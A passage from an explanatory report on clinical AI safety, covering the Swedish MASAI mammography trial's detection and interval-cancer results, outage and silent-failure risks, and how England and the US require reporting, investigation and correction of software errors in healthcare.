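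The researchers planned a safety check after 80,000 women, at which they could stop the trial if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000 women. The usual rate was 5, and the AI group's turned out to be 6.1. Its results by score show why a single reader could be enough for most women:

| Risk score | Women | Readers | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
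| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | 5,077 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 14 |
| No score | 306 | Two | 0 | – |

The software failed to score the 306 women in the last row, so they received the standard two readings. This is a good fallback because it starts automatically and uses a procedure the staff already know.

Radiologists still used their own judgment when Transpara flagged a mammogram. It flagged about the riskiest 1%, and radiologists were told to recall those women for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. In the first 80,000 women, it flagged 490, and radiologists recalled 189, of whom 136 had cancer. This is more encouraging than the mammogram experiment with deliberately wrong suggestions, although Transpara was probably right far more often.

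The table cannot show how many cancers a single reader missed among women with low scores. A reader who trusts a score of 2 may look less carefully, and there is no second reader to catch a cancer they miss.

### Cancers that appear between screenings

An interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. For example, a woman's mammogram might show a faint shadow. The software scores it 3, the only reader passes it, and she gets a letter saying that all is well. Fourteen months later she finds a lump. Until then, nobody had a reason to look at the image again. The next screening might have found a slower-growing cancer, but only after a delay of up to two years.

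Some interval cancers are fast-growing tumors that developed after the screening. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20% to 30% of interval cancers had looked highly suspicious on the earlier mammogram. Randomization should give both groups about the same number of new, fast-growing cancers, so a clear excess of interval cancers in one group would point to missed cases. The count also doesn't depend on a patient or doctor suspecting the software, because a cancer registry records the diagnosis either way.

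*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported detection and workload for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) later reported the interval cancers.

| Result | AI-supported reading | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
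| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers (calculated from the rates) | 82 | 93 |

The AI group thus needed 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms. Sensitivity, with interval cancers counted as missed, follows from the last two rows:

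338 ÷ (338 + 82) = 80.5% with AI

262 ÷ (262 + 93) = 73.8% without AI

The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial's main aim was to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it did so narrowly. This is strong evidence that halving the work did not cause many more missed cancers. It is much weaker evidence that AI prevents interval cancers, though Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) presents the difference as a reduction that the software achieved.

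Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. The next screening would probably have found many of the other 65, and earlier treatment may help those women. Some might never have caused illness, in which case finding them led to needless treatment and inflated the sensitivity figure. Reassuringly, the AI group had no more of the low-grade early cancers that are least likely to progress. The next round should help show whether the software only brought diagnoses forward, because if it did, the AI group should have fewer cancers left to find.

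### Tested features and untested ones

Both trials compared an entire AI-supported workflow with the usual one, so they can show that the workflow helped but not which parts of it were necessary.

| Feature | Evidence |
|---|---|
| AI Consult as a whole | Randomized: better notes and plans, no clear effect on recovery |
| AI scores, marks and single reading together | Randomized: more cancers found, far less reading |
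| Alerts in the background instead of on request | Penda changed versions, with no randomized comparison |
| Three colors instead of one kind of alert | Testing with clinicians before the launch |
| Coaching | Results before and after, while the software was also changing |
| Reading images before seeing the marks | All radiologists in the AI group had the same instruction |
| A clinician makes the final decision | True in every group, so never tested |

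Hernström and colleagues cite studies in Sweden and Hungary in which AI increased cancer detection by only 4% to 5%. They suggest that MASAI did better because its radiologists had both the scores and the marks while reading. That is plausible, but the studies also used different software.

A person had the final say in both trials, as the last row of the table shows, but that may not be why the tools were safe. Clinicians also had the final say at the hospitals where the Epic sepsis model performed poorly, and in the experiments where wrong advice misled them. In Nairobi and Sweden, the tools gave mostly good advice, and the people running them measured what clinicians did with it. Either of these could matter more than who makes the decision.

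### Outages, silent failures and years of use

Neither trial studied an outage. Ordinary practice can continue without either tool, and the control groups show roughly how well clinicians perform that way. But the clinicians in those groups were used to working without the tool, unlike a clinician who loses it after relying on it for years.

In Sweden, the main difficulty during an outage would be staffing. Double reading took about 2.07 readings per woman and AI-supported reading 1.15, so a program that had reduced its radiologists to match would need 80% more readings. For a program that screens 1,000 women a week, a two-week outage would add about 1,840 readings, or 37 hours of work at the rate of 50 an hour that Lång and colleagues assume. Most programs could probably manage this, since a mammogram, unlike an urgent phone call, can wait a few days. An outage of several months, like the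 longest ones after the Adastra attack, would be much harder to manage.

A silent failure would be more dangerous. If a new X-ray machine made Transpara's scores too low, cancers that should have had two readers would get one, and interval cancers would not reveal the problem for two years or more. A control chart like the one used for alert counts in Oregon could reveal it much faster. About 7.2% of women in the trial scored 10, which at 1,000 women a week would be 72. With limits of three standard deviations, a weekly count below 47 would signal a problem, so a fault that halved the number to 36 should show up in the first week. The weekly count could easily miss a fault that affected only one type of cancer, such as invasive lobular cancer, which is often hard to see on a mammogram. The AI group had 31 of these cancers and the control group had 40, a difference that may well be chance.

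Penda's green check mark would disappear if the model stopped responding, but a wrong green mark could falsely reassure the clinician. Neither Nairobi study tested whether clinicians check less carefully after seeing a green mark. During the randomized trial, a configuration error gave some control clinicians access to AI Consult, which led to 45 protocol violations. The team found the error quickly, but a busy clinic may not have people watching for such errors as a trial does.

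The Nairobi studies lasted about 11 and 12 weeks. MASAI ran for 20 months but covered only one screening round, and AJMC (2026) notes that less experienced radiologists might get different results. MASAI's radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms to read, so they kept practicing without AI. In routine use they might rarely read without it, and the colonoscopy studies don't settle whether that would erode their skill.

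Cancer detection in the AI group was 20% higher than in the control group after 80,000 women had been screened, and 29% higher by the end of the trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were learning to use the software and perhaps trusting it more. More trust would be welcome as long as the software stayed accurate, but Lång and colleagues warn that good results could encourage over-reliance. The Swedish team plans to store the trial's mammograms and use them to test new versions of the software against the known outcomes. These tests could show that an update had made the software less accurate, but not that a radiologist had stopped looking closely at mammograms with low scores.

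## Who must report, investigate and correct errors

In the Nairobi and Swedish trials, researchers watched for mistakes and could act on them. In an ordinary hospital, the first person to suspect an error is usually a nurse or doctor who cannot see how the tool works, so correcting the error depends on a report reaching someone who can. In England and the United States, the duties to report, investigate and correct errors depend partly on whether the software is legally a medical device.

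### One suspiciously low score

Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool that scores ward patients from 0 to 100 for their risk of sudden deterioration. After an upgrade to the record system, nurses enter oxygen treatment in a new field. The tool still reads the old one, so it scores every patient as if they were breathing ordinary air. A nurse sees a score of 12 for a man who is on oxygen and struggling to breathe. She calls a doctor, who moves him to intensive care, and he recovers.

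| Who | Duty in England | Duty in the US | How the report can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Report the event in the hospital's system | The same, usually under hospital policy | She reports a sick patient but doesn't mention the score. |
| Hospital | Share safety reports nationally and manage the tool's risks | Report deaths and serious injuries to which a device may have contributed | The safety team doesn't tell the people who maintain the software. |
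| Supplier | Assess the product's hazards and give hospitals the results | If the tool is a device, report serious harm and dangerous malfunctions | It attributes the fault to the hospital's settings and looks no further. |
| Device regulator | Act on reports about medical devices | The same | The software is not a device, or nobody has reported it. |

The hospital has the man's chart and the upgrade record, while the supplier knows how the tool handles a missing oxygen value and may have heard of the same problem elsewhere. An analyst with both sets of information could probably find the cause in an afternoon. At the VA, a suspicious drug warning reached national specialists the same day and led to a patch within a week, but the VA employed both the prescriber and the specialists.

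### England's safety standards

Two mandatory standards, published in 2018, cover the safety of health software in England. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer and DCB0160 to the organization that uses the product. Both require a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong, how it could harm patients and what will reduce the risk. They also require a safety case, which is an argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough to use.

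For the deterioration score, the hospital's log might include the entry "oxygen data do not reach the tool". The possible harm is a late response to a sick patient. A sensible control would be to enter a test patient on oxygen after every upgrade and check that the score rises. The hospital would then record how much risk remained. If nobody had thought of this hazard before the tool went live, someone should add it to the log after the nurse's report.

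That work falls to the clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in managing software risks. According to HSSIB, the officer must describe the risks, usually with help from the staff who use the software, and the hospital's executives then decide whether to go ahead. People in the health service told the investigators that it was still unclear how accountability was divided between officers and executives. Some officers also have too little time for the job.

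The officer depends on the supplier for information. Several hospitals told HSSIB that they might get a hazard log and safety case when they bought a system but only a note of the changes when the supplier upgraded it. Some suppliers refused to share safety documents before the hospital signed a contract, or asked for a non-disclosure agreement even afterward, when the hospital had lost most of its bargaining power.

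### What the prescribing investigation found

HSSIB's investigation of electronic prescribing in acute hospitals, published in May 2026, found no core national safety requirements for the design or purchase of most prescribing software, though cancer drugs have their own standards. The two general standards require suppliers and hospitals to manage risk but do not specify, for example, that the software must stop a tenfold overdose in a child.

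Compliance with the general standards was uneven, and nobody enforced them. NHS England received no information on whether hospitals complied. Its staff thought the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which inspects hospitals, was responsible for enforcing them. The CQC said it looked at outcomes, such as medication errors, and did not enforce the software standards, although it could ask to see the paperwork. Chief pharmacists reported that some inspectors asked about DCB0160 and others did not.

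Hospitals also put too much trust in the national purchasing list, which had 21 suppliers of prescribing software. Suppliers themselves declare that they meet the standards, and the organization that runs the list does not check their answers. HSSIB found that people still assumed a product on the list was good or safe.

It was also unclear which prescribing software counted as a medical device. In the UK the manufacturer decides, based on the product's intended purpose, and no regulator routinely checks the decision. The MHRA told the investigators that many prescribing systems may not qualify because another program does the clinical work. For example, when a doctor prescribes penicillin, the hospital's record software may check whether the patient is allergic, while the prescribing system displays the result. The record software can then count as a device even if the prescribing system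 does not. A fault in the prescribing system could hide a correct warning, so HSSIB called this arrangement a safety gap. Some manufacturers follow device standards anyway, without registering their products.

The classification also determines where problems can be reported. The MHRA's Yellow Card scheme collects reports of suspected problems with medicines and devices, so it does not cover prescribing software that isn't a device. The MHRA said it had received no Yellow Card reports about prescribing systems, although it had taken steps to encourage them after the investigation of Felicity's overdose. Because the scheme does not cover all prescribing software, the lack of reports is not evidence that these systems are safe.

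Hospitals must also use a separate national database, Learn from Patient Safety Events, which accepts reports about any digital technology. HSSIB searched it and found 127 reports of incidents attributed specifically to electronic prescribing. Many had blank answers or descriptions too vague to show how the software had contributed, and in some it was unclear what had happened. This is partly because a nurse who reports a missed dose may have no reason to suspect the software.

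### Six years from a report to a national alert

Even a clear report can take years to reach other hospitals. In 2019 a hospital pharmacist reported that staff had recorded penicillin allergies as allergies to penicillamine, a drug used mainly for rheumatoid arthritis and a rare liver disease. The two names appear close together in alphabetical menus. If a patient's record had the wrong entry, the allergy check could work as designed and still let a doctor prescribe penicillin.

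NHS England issued a national alert in 2025, after some patients had life-threatening reactions and at least one reportedly died. Hospitals had to find the affected patients, correct their records, improve training and work with suppliers to prevent the mistake from recurring. HSSIB does not explain the delay or say how many of the reactions happened after the first report. But any hospital that heard about the mistake in 2019 could have searched for patients with a recorded penicillamine allergy. Few people take penicillamine, so the list would have been short and most of the entries would probably have been wrong.

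HSSIB found that safety lessons about prescribing software often spread through user groups and professional networks instead of official systems. These groups and networks can be fast and well informed, but a hospital may miss the lessons if its pharmacist doesn't belong to the right one.

The investigators recommended national minimum safety requirements for prescribing software, expert checks on compliance with information standards, and more support for hospitals. They also asked the MHRA to clarify when prescribing software is a medical device, and the CQC to include DCB0160 in its assessments. HSSIB's predecessor had made a similar request in 2022, but the CQC abandoned the inspection framework it was developing at the time. After a change in the law, hospitals and suppliers will have to comply with newly issued information standards and could face penalties if they don't. HSSIB could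 not find out how anyone would monitor compliance.

### The National Commission on AI

The MHRA set up an independent National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. Its call for evidence drew 761 responses, and 73% of respondents thought the existing rules were not enough to ensure safety and performance (HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026)). People who are unhappy with the rules may have been more likely to respond, so the 73% figure does not measure opinion across the health service.

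The Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. Those most relevant to finding and correcting errors, as summarized in MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) and HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, are:

- **Staged authorization:** new AI models would start under close supervision, like learner drivers, and get fuller authorization after performing safely in practice.
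- **Continuous monitoring:** manufacturers would report performance more regularly and have a defined way to report a decline.
- **Incident reports:** the MHRA would improve the Yellow Card scheme and let the public search for safety information on particular AI devices, including adverse incidents.
- **Contracts:** agreements between suppliers and hospitals would set out who controls which risks.
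- **Enforcement:** the MHRA would have stronger powers, including fines for manufacturers that break the law.

The Commission also wants more scrutiny of some devices in Class I, the lowest risk class. Manufacturers can assign many AI products to this class themselves. The Commission said this leaves regulators with a limited understanding of the products' risks and benefits, and that some products may need more than self-registration before use.

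Continuous monitoring could catch the faulty deterioration score, but only if someone checks each hospital's alerts separately. If 50 similar hospitals use the tool and the upgrade at one of them halves its alerts, the national total falls by just 1%. The manufacturer may be best placed to collect the data, but the hospital is more likely to know that it changed the oxygen field that week.

In *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026), HSSIB welcomed the recommendations. Its interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, said that managing AI's risks could not be the job of any one organization. She supported clear accountability and wanted patients and staff to have easy ways to raise concerns. She also welcomed a recommendation that the MHRA advise manufacturers on human factors (how people actually use a product) during design and testing.

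On 6 October the government accepted all 44 recommendations and set out first steps for each, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). Jennifer Dixon, head of the Health Foundation, which did research for the Commission, said the real test would be whether the health service had the capacity and skills to monitor AI at the scale now needed.

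### AI that writes the notes

Ambient voice technology drafts the clinical note from what is said in a consultation. HSSIB announced an investigation of its use in hospitals shortly before the Commission reported. In *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*, HSSIB explains that it is investigating because adoption is accelerating while the safety implications are not fully understood, and because published work has concentrated on efficiency. HSSIB also saw signs that the routes for reporting AI incidents were too immature to be relied on to identify new risks. It expects to report in summer 2027, a few months after its separate investigation into the loss of electronic record systems.

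These products can affect decision support even if they give no advice. If a patient mentions a reaction to penicillin and the draft note omits it, the clinician may not add the allergy to the record, and a later allergy check will find nothing. The MHRA has confirmed that it does not regulate products as devices if their only purpose is to transcribe, summarize, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review. A hospital can still report such an omission to the national safety database, but only if someone notices it.

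### Which software the FDA regulates

US law exempts decision support from device regulation if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyze medical images or signals, such as heart tracings.
- It works from medical information, such as the patient's record or treatment guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- The professional can review the basis for each recommendation, and so does not have to rely primarily on the software.

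An allergy alert usually qualifies because it names both the drug and the recorded allergy. Software that grades retinal photographs does not qualify, even if it explains its results well, because it analyzes images. In its revised guidance of January 2026, the FDA relaxed the rules for software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. It does not intend to enforce device requirements for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

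It is harder to say whether the deterioration score counts as a device. The FDA worries most about over-reliance when time is short, so an urgent alarm is likely to count as one. In practice this has been less clear, since hundreds of hospitals used Epic's sepsis model before the FDA had authorized any AI sepsis tool.

If the score is a device, a US hospital has ten working days to report a death to the FDA and the manufacturer, or a serious injury to the manufacturer. In the example, the nurse acted in time. If the low score caused no serious injury, the hospital could report it voluntarily but would not have to. The manufacturer generally has 30 days to report a malfunction that could contribute to death or serious injury if it happened again. That duty is broader than the hospital's, but the manufacturer may never learn of the problem unless the hospital tells it. If the score is not a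 device, neither has to report the problem to the FDA.

### Adverse events and recalls

The FDA publishes device reports in a database called MAUDE. A report can show that a problem may have occurred, and several similar reports can justify an investigation. Like other collections of incident reports, MAUDE cannot show how often a tool fails. The FDA also warns that reports may be incomplete or inaccurate and do not establish that the device caused the harm. These weaknesses matter more for AI than for a device that visibly breaks, because when software and a radiologist both miss a cancer on a scan, the result looks like an ordinary missed diagnosis.

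Recalls are better evidence of a fault because the manufacturer has usually had to identify a problem and act on it. For software, that often means issuing an update rather than taking back the product. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (*JAMA Health Forum*, 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by November 2024. Sixty of them (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls, most commonly for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorization, which is a good reason to monitor devices closely in their first months of use.

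The 6.3% does not measure how many AI devices are faulty. Some of the devices were new and had had little time to fail, and a company that tests its product carefully may recall it more often than one that does not. The study also could not cover software outside device regulation, so it would not have included any of the rule failures at the Brigham, which arose in the hospital's own system.

ECRI, a nonprofit that studies patient safety, launched a network for reporting AI errors in August 2026. A network like this could collect reports of near misses and of faults in software that the FDA does not regulate, but only if staff recognize that the AI was involved. US hospitals can also send confidential reports to patient safety organizations, and federal law largely keeps those reports out of lawsuits. This protection encourages candor, but the FDA and other hospitals may not learn the details.

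### Who pays for a mistake

Legal responsibility can affect who is willing to report. If the nurse had trusted the score of 12 and the man had died, his family could have asked whether she, the hospital or the supplier was at fault. They could not have sued the AI itself, because AI has no legal personality in England and Wales. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group led by a senior judge, has confirmed this, according to *AI in healthcare*, the law firm Browne Jacobson's commentary on the Commission's work.

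Medical Protection, which supports doctors facing legal claims, welcomed the National Commission's recognition that clinicians could become a "liability sink", taking the blame for errors they cannot realistically prevent. But it was disappointed that the Commission made no specific recommendations on updating product liability law. Although Medical Protection has an interest in shifting costs away from its members, the experiments on automation bias support its concern, because many competent clinicians followed wrong advice even when they knew the tool could err.

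### The case for and against more regulation

Many of the failures described so far could not have been caught by pre-sale approval. Felicity's hospital had software that could check dose ranges, but had not set up the check for dalteparin. At the Brigham, a drug code changed years after the rule was written. The deterioration score might pass all of the developer's tests and still fail after a hospital changes one field.

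England's ePRaSE program has hospitals try test prescriptions for fictional patients and record whether their software responds safely. HSSIB reports that hospitals with the same manufacturer's product differed markedly in how well they reduced prescribing risks, and that local configuration and maintenance mattered more than the manufacturer's design. This seems to favor leaving safety to hospitals, since they choose the settings.

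Many hospitals lack the staff to do this work. Staff told HSSIB about recruitment problems, redundancies and temporary project teams that disbanded once the software was running. Clare Crowley, who worked on the investigation, said in HSSIB's *NHS hospitals shouldering digital prescribing safety risks* (2026) that not all hospitals had the capacity, capability or support to make sure their software was safe. Several manufacturers said that their responsibility ended once a hospital had configured the product. In civil aviation, the manufacturer has to approve changes to safety-critical software, including safety-related settings. Applying that rule to every change would slow down hospitals that adjust alerts every week, but it could work for the few settings that prevent fatal doses.

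Some people told HSSIB that national prescribing requirements would have been useful when the technology was new, but could now constrain companies that had built products for a global market. If the rules were too strict, some companies might stop selling in England. Rules can also slow repairs. The National Commission found that the current framework makes it hard to update AI models, even though they need updates to stay accurate.

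Every hospital now writes its own list of safety requirements, which duplicates a lot of work and produces uneven results. One manufacturer said hospitals sometimes left out essential requirements that it knew they would want. National requirements would spare hospitals some of that work and allow the purchasing list to require more than self-declared compliance with general standards. On balance, HSSIB found support for a mandatory core that hospitals could add to.

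National reporting and local testing also find different faults. Suppose an error in a product endangers one patient a year at each of 100 hospitals, too few for any hospital to see a pattern. If staff report one case in ten and half of the reports name the software, the national database receives five useful reports a year, which might be enough to reveal the problem. But if the error comes from one hospital's settings, all the cases occur there, and a national search would find nothing unusual about the product. Staff at that hospital could find the fault in minutes by using a test patient on oxygen.

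There is a strong case for regularly testing the software as each hospital has set it up, and for testing it again after major changes. HSSIB's predecessor recommended in 2019 that the health service consider making an annual ePRaSE test mandatory. In 2026 HSSIB was still only encouraging hospitals and manufacturers to take part.
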